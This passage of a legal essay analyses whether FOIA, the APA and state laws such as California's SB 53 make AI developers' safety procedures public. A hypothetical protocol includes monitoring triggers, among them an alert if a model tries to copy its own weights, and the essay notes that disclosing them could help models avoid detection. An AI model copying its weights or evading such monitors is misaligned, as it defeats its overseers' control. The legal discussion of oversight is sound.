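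Exemption 5 did not cover the guidelines either, because they were settled instructions, not advice about what to decide. The department had raised Exemption 7 too late. As for the drug dealers, the court essentially answered that Congress must fix any mistake it had made in drafting the law.

Three years later, in *Crooker v. Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco & Firearms* (1981), the same court changed its mind about Exemption 2. The case concerned parts of a manual that trained agents in surveillance. According to the Department of Justice's *Significant New Decisions*, the new test allowed an agency to withhold a law enforcement manual if the document was predominantly internal and its disclosure would significantly risk circumvention of regulations or statutes. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to undermine law enforcement agencies. They also did not regard the manual as secret law,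 because it instructed agents and set no rules for the public.

*Crooker* is attractive as policy, because a surveillance manual is much more useful to suspects than to anyone else. But the judges had put the new rule into an exemption about personnel, which was not limited to law enforcement. Three other appeals courts adopted the rule, and lawyers began to call it "High 2", as opposed to "Low 2" for ordinary staff matters.

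The Supreme Court rejected High 2 in *Milner v. Department of the Navy*, decided on March 7, 2011. Glen Milner, a Washington State resident, had asked the Navy for data and maps about explosives at a nearby base. The data specified minimum distances between stores of munitions, and the maps showed what an explosion would do. The Navy refused because it feared for the security of the base and the surrounding community, and two lower courts agreed that the maps could help a terrorist choose a target. Within two weeks of the Supreme Court's decision, *Cell Phone Tracking ACLU Letter Regarding Recent Supreme Court Decision Milner* (Crump, 2011) cited it against the government in a dispute over the names of criminal cases.

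Justice Elena Kagan, writing for eight of the nine justices in the opinion that Crump attached, accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in secrecy. She still ruled against it because Exemption 2 covers the conditions on which people work for an agency, and the maps were about explosives. She also noted that in 1986 Congress had added a similar circumvention test to Exemption 7(E), which applies only to law enforcement records. She reasoned that this amendment would have been pointless if Exemption 2 already protected the same documents and many others.

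The government also argued that "personnel rules" could mean rules for personnel to follow. Kagan answered that agencies act through their personnel, so this reading would exempt practically every internal rule. She had some evidence that agencies were already overusing the exemption. The Forest Service had wrongly invoked it to withhold the locations of birds' nests, and newspapers told the Court that departments had cited Exemption 2 more than 72,000 times in 2009. That count combines High 2 with routine personnel matters, and Kagan did not doubt that many of the refusals were proper.

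Justice Stephen Breyer dissented because he thought the *Crooker* test had worked well enough for 30 years and the Court should leave it alone. His concern about a gap was reasonable, and the Department of Justice's *Exemption 2 After the Supreme Court's Ruling in Milner* conceded that some sensitive records would inevitably fit no exemption. It advised agencies to consider classifying such records, and to ask Congress for a new statute if they expected the problem to recur. Congress passed one for the military in December 2011, allowing the Defense Department to withhold security information about critical infrastructure, including explosives safety data, if the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the need for secrecy. Civilian agencies did not get a general replacement for High 2.

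### Procedures that stayed secret

Agencies have had more success with Exemption 7. Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority in *Milner* but added that law enforcement includes preventing crime and maintaining security as well as investigating past offences. The D.C. Circuit took a similar view in 2014, when it let a federal commission withhold emergency action plans for dams on the Rio Grande and maps of the land that would flood if a dam failed, even though the commission is not a police force.

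The court went further in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. Department of Homeland Security* (2015). EPIC, the group that had challenged the airport scanners, asked for Standard Operating Procedure 303. This is the government's protocol for shutting down mobile phone networks in an emergency, for instance to stop someone detonating a bomb by phone. The protocol included questions for verifying that a shutdown request was genuine. The department said that anyone who knew these questions might impersonate an official and interfere with a shutdown.

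A trial judge ordered disclosure, partly because the department could not identify the individuals whom release would endanger. The D.C. Circuit reversed. Exemption 7(F) protects "any individual", and the court thought it enough that people near an unexploded bomb would be at risk, even if the department could not say who they would be. It sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether some parts could be separated and released. The ruling makes it easier for agencies to withhold security procedures, many of which protect people whom nobody can name in advance. But the department still had to show a law enforcement purpose and a plausible way that publication could lead to physical harm.

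Legal advice can also stay secret. In *Electronic Frontier Foundation v. Department of Justice* (2014), a digital rights group sought an opinion that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had written for the FBI about obtaining telephone records. The group argued that the opinion was working law of the kind described by the Supreme Court in *Sears*. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the office could advise the FBI on what the law permitted but could not set the FBI's policy, and the FBI had not adopted the opinion.

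This distinction is easy to criticise because agencies normally treat the office's legal conclusions as binding, so an opinion may decide what officials can do even if none of them formally adopts it. The Regulatory Review's *Affirmatively Disclosing Agency Legal Materials* (2023) lists the office's formal opinions among six kinds of document whose disclosure Congress should address more clearly.

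The government lost a similar argument in *New York Times v. Department of Justice* (2014), about a memo on the legality of killing a US citizen in Yemen with a drone. The memo was originally protected as legal advice, but senior officials had since defended its reasoning in public, and the department had released a white paper covering much of the same ground. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held that the government had thereby given up its right to withhold the legal analysis, and ordered it to release a redacted version of the memo. An agency that describes its legal reasoning to reassure the public may therefore lose the right to keep that reasoning secret.

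*Gilmore v. Gonzales* (2006) concerned a secret rule that applied directly to the public. In July 2002, John Gilmore tried to board flights without showing identification. Airline staff told him that government rules required identification but could not show him the text, which was in a confidential security directive. He sued, arguing among other things that the unpublished rule violated due process.

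The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, read the directive in private and upheld the policy against Gilmore's challenge. The airlines had told him that passengers could either show identification or undergo a more intensive search, so he had actual notice of what the rule required, and he faced no criminal penalty for refusing. Because the court did not release the directive, Gilmore had to rely on the judges to check whether the airline staff had described it correctly.

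### A worked example: five clauses of an AI protocol

Suppose a federal department's laboratory, staffed by government employees, builds an AI model. The staff use the model themselves and let some universities and companies use it too. The laboratory adopts a five-clause deployment protocol, which it has neither classified nor published, and no special statute protects it. The table gives the likely answers for each clause.

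| Clause | Public comment first? | Publish without a request? | Withhold if someone asks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves release | Probably not | In outline | Mostly no |
| Capability thresholds | **Uncertain** | Probably yes | No for the thresholds; **uncertain** for the test questions |
| Monitoring triggers | Probably not; **uncertain** if they suspend users automatically | Probably not | **Uncertain** |
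| Customer access | **Uncertain** | Yes | Mostly no |
| Incident response | Probably not, unless it binds users | Only the parts that affect users | Partly; **uncertain** for accidents |

The approval clause requires the director and a safety panel to sign a form before the laboratory releases a model. The laboratory could adopt the clause without inviting public comment because it concerns internal organisation. If outsiders apply to the laboratory for decisions, it should publish where they apply, who decides, and roughly how. It would have trouble withholding the rest from a requester. After *Milner*, Exemption 2 does not cover the clause because it does not concern conditions of employment. Exemption 5 does not protect it as advice because the laboratory has adopted it. The laboratory could still withhold a panel member's memo recommending against a particular release.

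Under the second clause, the laboratory will not release a model that scores above a set threshold on tests of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. It is hard to predict whether this clause needs public comment. If the director may make exceptions, it looks like a policy statement, which is exempt. A fixed limit looks more like a binding rule, but a court might ask whom it binds, since nobody has a right to use the laboratory's model. Either way, the laboratory has adopted the threshold as a policy, so one of the two publication duties should cover it. Publishing the test questions could be dangerous. The laboratory might be able to classify them, but if it did not, it would have to argue that a scientific test was a law enforcement record in order to withhold them. This may be one of the gaps that *Milner* left.

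The monitoring clause has two triggers. The laboratory suspends a user who sends more than 20 suspicious questions about toxins in a day, and it alerts an engineer if the model tries to copy its own weights. Before 2011 the laboratory could probably have withheld both under High 2. Now it would need Exemption 7(E) to withhold the first. The argument for secrecy is the same as the one about drug quantities in *Jordan*, because a user who knew the limit could stop at 20. The laboratory would still have to persuade a court that it set the trigger to detect or prevent crime, and judges tend to examine such claims more closely when law enforcement is not an agency's main job. The second trigger is harder to protect because a malfunctioning model is not breaking any law. Unless the laboratory wrote that trigger to catch intruders or sabotage by staff, it might have to disclose it, even if disclosure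 would help someone train a model to avoid detection.

The customer clause limits access to accredited institutions that verify their users' identities. Like the scanner policy, it binds people outside the agency. But if the government owns the model and customers use it by agreement, the clause might fall within section 553's exemption for public property, benefits and contracts. Some agencies have promised in their own regulations to take public comment on such matters anyway, so whether comment is required could vary between departments.

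The duty to publish is clearer here because the clause sets general conditions for outsiders. If the laboratory rejected a university under an unpublished condition, the university could rely on *Ruiz*. The laboratory could avoid that result by sending every applicant the conditions in advance, which would count as actual notice, but it would still not have fulfilled its duty to the general public. Exemption 7(E) might let the laboratory withhold the checks it uses to spot forged documents.

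The incident clause specifies who can shut the model down, how staff confirm that a shutdown order is genuine, and when the laboratory will notify users. The confirmation steps resemble those in Standard Operating Procedure 303. If an impostor could use them to keep a dangerous model running or disable a safeguard, Exemption 7(F) would probably apply, provided that the laboratory could show a law enforcement purpose. Such a purpose is plausible for a plan to deal with theft or attack but doubtful for one that covers only accidents. The laboratory should post its promise to notify users even if it can withhold the rest of the clause, because the promise affects people outside the laboratory and would not help an attacker.

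## Does administrative law reach private AI developers?

Administrative law does not currently reach private AI developers directly. The APA and FOIA bind agencies, and a company does not become an agency by writing important rules, obeying regulators or working for the government. Courts sometimes treat a private company as part of the government under the Constitution, but the leading developers do not appear to meet the tests. Even if they did, the Constitution would not require them to take public comment. People who want a developer's documents have a better chance of getting them from an agency that holds copies, although FOIA protects business information quite strongly.

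### What counts as an agency

The APA's definition of "agency", reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, covers "each authority of the Government of the United States", apart from Congress, the courts and a few other bodies. Courts have generally read "authority" to mean a body with real decision-making power, so an office that only advises the President is not an agency. The power must also belong to the government. A developer's board may have complete control over a model, but that control comes from the company's owners and company law.

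FOIA defines "agency" more broadly than the APA does. According to FOIA Wiki's *Entities Subject to FOIA*, it starts from the APA's wording and adds government corporations, "Government controlled" corporations and other establishments in the executive branch. Congress added this list in 1974, and according to Access Reports, FOIA had not defined "agency" before then. The *Administrative Law Primer* warns that "agency" can mean different things in different statutes, so a body may have to answer FOIA requests but not follow the rest of the APA.

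A private developer could conceivably enter the list only as a government-controlled corporation. Counsel Stack's *Government corporation* gives the general definitions in Title 5, which are based on ownership or control by the United States. The committee that settled the 1974 text said it did not intend to cover corporations that receive federal money but are neither chartered nor controlled by the government, such as the Corporation for Public Broadcasting. In 1976, by contrast, the D.C. Circuit held that FOIA covered Freddie Mac, a mortgage finance company chartered by Congress and run by presidential appointees.

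Feiser's *Privatization and the Freedom of Information Act* sorts the federal decisions by two factors, government control and "functional equivalence", meaning that a private body does an agency's work. Functional equivalence would be the more promising argument against a developer, but it has not helped requesters much in federal court. In 1981 the D.C. Circuit held that a doctors' organisation was not an agency even though it reviewed the treatment of Medicare patients under a federal contract.

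### The argument for covering developers

The best argument for applying administrative law to private developers is that their rules affect the public. A developer decides how much help its model may give with biology, or which organisations may use a model that can break into computer systems. The public bears some of the risk if the developer gets this wrong, but has no say in the rule. If Congress gave the same decisions to a federal agency, the agency might have to take public comment on them.

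Developers also work closely with the government. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test their models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that all the major US developers were now taking part. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs the tests and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Developers frequently give it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

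In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs agencies to work with the private sector on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to certain powerful models. "Trusted partners" could then use those models before the general public. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the framework's text, calls the result a "secret de facto regulatory regime" in its *Complaint* (2026).

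These facts support a claim against the agencies more than one against the companies. If officials choose who may use a model, they are exercising public power and should have to explain its legal basis. Even then, a developer's own testing rules would count as government rules only if a court found that the developer was a state actor, a private party whose conduct the courts treat as the government's.

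### Why close ties to government have not been enough

Regulation does not make a company a state actor, even when the company has something like a monopoly. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania woman sued an electricity company that had cut off her supply without notice or a hearing. The company had filed terms of service with the state's utility commission that let it cut off customers who didn't pay, and the commission had let them take effect. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the company. To treat the cutoff as state action, the Court required a close connection between the state and that particular act, and the commission had never ordered the practice.

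*Jackson* is the most useful of these cases for AI because some laws now require developers to file safety documents with a public office. Under the Court's reasoning, a developer that files its framework is still responsible for its own choices, and probably remains so even if a regulator approves the document. The dissenting justices thought a state-supported monopoly over an essential service was enough to make a company's conduct state action. Their view would not obviously cover AI developers either, since several compete for the same customers.

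Public funding has not been enough to make a private organisation's decisions the state's either. *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) concerned nursing home patients in New York whose care the state largely paid for through Medicaid. The homes' doctors decided that some patients needed less intensive care and should move, and the state then reduced the payments. The state required the homes to make such assessments and supplied the forms. The Supreme Court still held that the decisions were private, because the doctors had applied their own professional judgement. The state would be responsible only if it had coerced the decisions or encouraged them so strongly that they were really its own.

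On the same day, in *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn*, the Court held that a private school was not a state actor when it dismissed staff, although it taught pupils under government contracts and public funds had recently supplied at least 90 percent of its budget. AI developers get a much smaller share of their income from government. A contract also doesn't necessarily give the government much control. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on autonomous weapons for the Pentagon, which then designated the company a supply chain risk.

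The remaining argument is that what developers do is important to the public. A private party can be a state actor if it performs a function that governments have traditionally and exclusively performed, such as running an election. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run Manhattan's public access cable channels, which state rules required to be open to all comers. Two producers sued under the First Amendment after the nonprofit showed their film criticising the nonprofit and then suspended them. The Court ruled against them 5–4 because private organisations had often run such channels.

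Companies have long written safety rules for their own products, in dangerous industries as well as ordinary ones. That makes it difficult to call the activity exclusively governmental, even if a critic could argue that protecting the public from weapons and cyberattacks is a very old function of government. The dissenting justices in *Halleck* reasoned instead that the city had a legal interest in the channels and had handed their management to the nonprofit. A developer that builds a model with its own money has received nothing comparable from the government.

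### What could change the answer

In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (1995), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bound Amtrak, the passenger railway, which had refused to display an artist's political advertisement at Penn Station in New York. Amtrak argued that it was a private corporation. The Court disagreed because Congress had created Amtrak by a special law to pursue government goals, and the government kept permanent authority to appoint most of its directors.

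The table applies these decisions to changes that might bring a developer closer to government.

| Change in the facts | Would constitutional duties bind the developer? | Would the APA or FOIA apply? |
|---|---|---|
| An agency orders a developer to withdraw a model | Possibly, for that act alone | To the agency, subject to exceptions |
| The government buys a minority of a developer's shares | Probably not | Not to the developer |
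| Officials take over a developer temporarily in an emergency | Probably not | Uncertain for FOIA; probably not the APA |
| Congress founds an AI company and the President permanently appoints most of its directors | Yes | Probably both, unless Congress exempts the company |
| Congress gives an industry body power to write binding safety rules | Uncertain | The APA would normally apply to the agency that approves the rules |

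In 2017, the D.C. Circuit held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not a state actor, even though the government had controlled it since the financial crisis of 2008. The court reasoned that this control was not permanent in the sense *Lebron* required.

Protect Democracy alleges that on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive that led the company to suspend two models worldwide within 90 minutes. If the directive required the suspension, the suspension counts as the government's decision under *Blum*, even though Anthropic's staff carried it out. Anthropic's other rules would still count as private action. The public would probably not have had a right to comment on the directive, because the 2018 statute that authorizes most of the bureau's export controls exempts them from the APA's rulemaking requirements.

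An industry body with power to bind its competitors would raise a different constitutional problem. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set hours and wages for the others. Four years later, it upheld a revised scheme in which the producers proposed prices and a federal commission decided whether to adopt them. In 2025, the Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme with a similar division of work, because the private company that helped run it was subordinate to the Federal Communications Commission.

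If Congress wanted developers to write joint safety standards with the force of law, it would need to give an agency real power to reject them. The agency's approval could then require notice and comment, much as the Securities and Exchange Commission publishes stock exchanges' proposed rules for comment. A developer that writes rules only for its own staff and products has no such delegated power, however many people the rules affect.

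### State actors do not have to take public comment

Even if a court found that a developer was a state actor, the APA would not automatically apply. Congress had declared that Amtrak was not a government agency. In *Lebron*, Justice Antonin Scalia accepted that this settled whether statutes such as the APA applied to Amtrak, but he wrote that Congress could not exempt it from the Constitution. Congress separately made Amtrak subject to FOIA in any year when it receives a federal subsidy. The Constitution also binds the President, but the Supreme Court held in 1992 that he is not an agency under the APA.

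The Constitution gives little help to someone who wants to read or influence a general rule. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), a Denver property owner objected that the state had raised the valuation of all the city's property by 40 percent without hearing from him. The Supreme Court held that due process does not entitle everyone to a hearing on a rule that affects many people. The Court confirmed in *McBurney v. Young* (2013) that the Constitution also contains no general right to government documents.

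If a developer were a state actor, a user whose account it closed might be able to demand a fair procedure, like the Houston teachers who could not check their scores. But no one could demand to comment on a draft safety framework. State-actor status would also have large effects beyond disclosure of the company's rules. The First Amendment would restrict the developer's power to refuse customers because of their opinions, and might limit what it could stop its model from saying.

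### Company documents in government files

FOIA applies to "agency records", which can include documents that a company wrote. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), the agency must have created or obtained the document and must have controlled it when the request arrived. An agency's right to obtain a document does not by itself make that document an agency record.

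The main authority is *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). University researchers had received about $15 million in federal grants to study diabetes treatments. They reported that one common drug appeared to increase deaths from heart disease, and the Food and Drug Administration proposed a warning on its label. Doctors who doubted the finding asked the government for the raw data, more than 55 million records. The grant terms entitled the health department to obtain the data, but it had never done so.

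The Court ruled against the doctors. The researchers owned and kept the data, and FOIA did not require the department to use its right to collect them. The grants also had not turned the researchers into an agency, which would have taken "extensive, detailed, and virtually day-to-day supervision". Justice William Brennan dissented because the government had paid for the study and was relying on it to make policy. His objection is strong, since the doctors could not properly test the basis for the proposed warning without the data.

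Congress partly agreed with him. A 1998 law led to rules that let people request research data produced under certain federal awards if the government used the published findings in making a rule with the force of law. Those rules would rarely apply to AI safety tests, which developers mostly pay for themselves.

Under *Forsham*, agencies can easily learn about a developer's procedures without exposing them to FOIA. If federal evaluators read a company's monitoring instructions on the company's own computer and took no copy, their notes would be agency records, but the instructions would not. If they took a copy and properly returned it before anyone requested it, FOIA would generally not require them to retrieve it. But an agency can't avoid FOIA by paying a contractor to store its files, because Congress closed that loophole in 2007.

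### Confidential business information

A developer's document that does reach an agency's files may fall under Exemption 4. The exemption protects trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person. Disputes are usually about whether the information is "confidential".

For decades, when a company had been required to supply information, courts usually asked whether releasing it would substantially harm the company's competitive position. They gave more protection to information supplied voluntarily. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), an association of nuclear power companies had given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its reports on safety incidents on condition that the commission kept them confidential. A campaign group requested the reports, but the full D.C. Circuit let the commission withhold them because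 the association did not customarily make them public. The judges were concerned that companies would stop volunteering information if agencies released it, and the same argument could be made about voluntary AI testing.

*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) broadened the exemption for everyone. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received from food stamps. After the newspaper won at trial, the department did not appeal, but a grocers' trade association took over the case. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the association did not have to show substantial competitive harm. Information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

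A developer could fairly easily meet this test for unpublished operating procedures, but not for material it had already put in a system card. A law requiring publication would therefore also remove Exemption 4 protection from whatever the developer published.

The information must still be commercial, and in 2023 the D.C. Circuit rejected a broad reading of that word. The case concerned companies that supplied the Bureau of Prisons with execution drugs, and the court held that possible harm to their business from disclosure was not enough to make their names commercial. Test results for a product are usually commercial, but a developer might find it harder to show that a report on how its employees raise safety concerns is commercial.

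To withhold a record, an agency must also foresee harm from disclosing it. Congress added this requirement in 2016, too late to apply to the *Argus Leader* request. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that the government must show harm to the company's commercial or financial interests, which restores part of the inquiry that the Supreme Court had removed. A developer can probably explain how a rival would use its test methods, but it is harder to see what a rival would gain from a rule that two managers must approve a model release.

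Agencies can waive many FOIA exemptions, but they have less freedom with business information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose much of it without legal authority. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the car maker tried to stop the government from releasing reports on its employment practices. The Supreme Court held that FOIA gave Chrysler no right to block the release but that the company could challenge the decision under the APA, in what lawyers call a "reverse FOIA" suit. Since 1987 agencies have generally had to warn a company before releasing information it has marked confidential, giving it time to object or sue. A developer can therefore use the APA to keep its procedures out of public view, even though the public cannot use it to make the developer publish them.

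### State public records laws

Some states are more willing to treat a private contractor as a public body. Connecticut's courts ask whether a contractor performs a governmental function, how much public money it receives, how closely the government regulates or directs it, and whether the government created it. The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted a similar approach in 2002. It held that a nonprofit funded almost entirely by state contracts to administer subsidised childcare was the functional equivalent of a government agency and had to open its records.

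The Texas Supreme Court took a narrower view in *Greater Houston Partnership v. Paxton* (2015). The partnership promoted economic development for Houston, but the city's payments made up only a small part of its income. The court held that the partnership was not a public body because it did not depend on public money to exist.

A large AI developer would probably fail even Connecticut's test, since private founders created it and private customers and investors supply most of its money. A small firm that used an AI model to run a state's benefit assessments and had no other customers might pass. Even then, the most obvious public records would concern the assessments, and a request might not reach the safety framework of the separate company that built the model. If a state office holds a developer's filings, the secrecy provisions in the state's AI law may also prevent their release.

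### Records of federal model testing

CAISI's agreements with developers and its reports on their models are agency records, but the agency may be able to withhold them from the public. FOIA Exemption 4 would probably cover technical details that a developer supplied under a promise of confidentiality. It is less likely to cover CAISI's own conclusions, because the agency did not obtain them from a company, although a report may repeat confidential material. Officials could also classify a finding or withhold a draft as internal advice.

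Protect Democracy's lawsuit is the first substantial test of how FOIA applies to the newer review framework. In early August 2026, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished and suggested that it was unclassified, but declined to describe it. Protect Democracy requested the framework from four agencies on August 7 and sued them on September 1. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results of a review or say whether a company had taken part.

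The government agreed in September to a narrower request but later declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The government found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld every page, according to its October 30 letter and index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

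One of them is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The government claims that it is classified, protected by a cybersecurity statute, and privileged under Exemption 5. The official's remark in August casts some doubt on the first claim but does not settle it, because the government can sometimes classify a document after someone has requested it. Exemption 5 protects communications within the government, so that claim looks weaker if, as Protect Democracy alleges, officials have shared the framework with AI companies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to apply the exemption to papers in which Native American tribes had argued for their own water rights to the Interior Department. A finished framework is also hard to describe as internal advice if officials have given it to the companies it concerns.

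Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early. The government relies partly on Exemption 4 because it took the names from the companies' confidential customer lists. Customer lists are typical commercial information, but these messages also record which organisations the government cleared for access. The public has a stronger interest in that decision than in an ordinary customer list. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

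The government may also argue that it has created no binding rules. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any authority to create a licensing requirement. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) nevertheless calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. If companies really can refuse to take part, the framework probably does not need notice and comment. If officials block a release in practice until a company cooperates, a court might look past the word "voluntary", as courts have done with the labels on other agency documents. Either way, a victory for Protect Democracy would reveal what the government asks of developers, but the developers' own operating procedures could remain secret.

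### Procurement records

An agency that buys access to a model will hold a contract and perhaps many supporting documents, such as security questionnaires and test results. The contract is an agency record. A federal statute generally forbids agencies from releasing a bidder's competitive proposal under FOIA, except for any part that the final contract sets out or incorporates by reference.

Disclosure can therefore depend on how the contract is drafted. If a developer describes its incident response plan in a proposal and the contract requires only "adequate security", the statutory bar still covers the plan. If the contract incorporates the plan, a requester can ask for it, though the developer may still claim Exemption 4. An agency that wants the public to see the plan would do better to negotiate for its publication before signing. It could not use negotiation to learn about models it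 does not buy, or to bind a developer that would rather lose the sale.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

Under President Biden, the Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report regularly on their safety work. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the aim was to help the government understand the capabilities and security of the most advanced systems. BIS had already sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024.

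The proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, would have applied to owners of very large computing clusters and to anyone in the United States who planned to train, within the next six months, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations. They would have notified the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) every quarter, and BIS would have replied with questions to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover how they protected training and model weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

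The proposal appears to be dormant. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) listed it as unfinished in November 2024. In January 2025, on its first day in office according to Mondaq, the new administration revoked the executive order that had called for the reports. No final rule or formal withdrawal seems to have followed. Developers do not have to file anything under a proposed rule. The proposal cited the Defense Production Act, a statute about industrial capacity for national defence, and a later administration could try to rely on that Act again if it remained in force.

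Reviving the proposal would do little to give the public access to safety procedures. The public could comment on the proposed reporting rule until October 11, 2024, but the reports would have gone only to the government. BIS promised to treat every answer as confidential, and the Act forbids the government to publish such information unless the President determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence.

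## What must AI developers already publish about their safety procedures?

A California law in force since January 1, 2026 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, while the European Union requires developers to disclose more to the regulator and less to the public. None of these laws clearly covers detailed operating procedures, and none lets outsiders comment on a developer's rules before the developer adopts them. Congress could override the state laws, as the Trump administration wants.

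### Who must comply in California

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the oldest of the three state laws and the template for the others. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to include a way to shut down their models and to hire outside auditors, and would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, adopts key elements of the group's report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

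The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

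Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each model they release, such as its release date, intended uses and any general restrictions. They must also report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large developers, so California would need some other law to fine a smaller company for breaking these rules.

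Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected to the revenue test in a joint letter quoted in the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025). They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as evidence that small companies can build powerful and risky models. The objection has some force, because a start-up with generous investors but little revenue could pass the computing threshold and still have to publish very little.

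The framework has to address only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Companies do not have to publish their rules on privacy, discrimination or harm to individual users.

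### What the framework must describe

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover ten subjects. The developer must describe how it sets and tests capability thresholds, applies safeguards, and reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights, responds to incidents, and addresses the risks of internal use. Finally, it must cover its internal governance, its use of national and international standards, and how it updates the framework.

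The law sets no minimum standard for any of these. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, notes that developers need only explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A company that made little use of outside assessors could apparently comply by describing that limited use.

SB 53 is less clear about how much operating detail the framework must contain. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk, which on its own could cover a monitoring manual. But the publication clause requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each subject, and a general description would seem to satisfy that. In their letter, the business groups welcomed late amendments to the level of detail required, which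 also suggests the narrower reading. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a guide to complying with New York's similar law, treats operating procedures as support for the published framework rather than part of it.

If a large private developer adopted the imaginary federal laboratory's five-clause protocol, SB 53 would require it to describe its capability thresholds, how it decides on a release, and how it responds to incidents. It would also have to publish general restrictions on customers when it released the model. It might have to disclose that it monitors users, but probably not that it suspends anyone who asks more than 20 suspicious questions about toxins in a day.

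Even if the number 20 appeared in the framework, the developer could probably redact it. SB 53 allows redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can do so safely, and must keep the full text for five years. No official has to approve a redaction, and the law does not expressly entitle any official to see the full text. SB 1047 would have let the state's Attorney General request unredacted copies. Under SB 53, the Attorney General would presumably have to use general investigative powers or go to court.

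The business groups thought the law still required too much. They would have preferred to exempt sensitive information altogether, so that developers did not have to justify leaving it out. That would have made the framework harder to evaluate, because readers could not have told whether a company had no rule on a subject or was withholding one.

A large developer also has to publish a report whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and anything else the developer did to satisfy its framework. A system card can serve as this report. A model that only employees use does not require a report, because release means making the model available to third parties.

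### The duty to follow the framework

SB 53 also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes. If it does not, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The same limit applies if a developer fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. A statement made in good faith is not a violation if it was reasonable in the circumstances.

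An earlier version of the bill had a maximum penalty of $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company large enough to owe it. The business groups called this excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. Anthropic supported the bill, arguing in its own letter that without a legal duty, developers would have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete.

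The law therefore gives developers a reason to be vague. Suppose one company promises that two named executives will approve every release, and another promises an "appropriate review". If an executive is away and a colleague signs instead, the first company has broken its framework. It is hard to see how the second could clearly break its promise except by holding no review at all. A developer with cautious lawyers may therefore publish a weaker commitment than the one its staff actually follow.

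A developer can also change its framework at any time, including to loosen a safeguard. SB 53 requires the developer to review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material modification, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material", so the developer is the first to judge whether a change qualifies.

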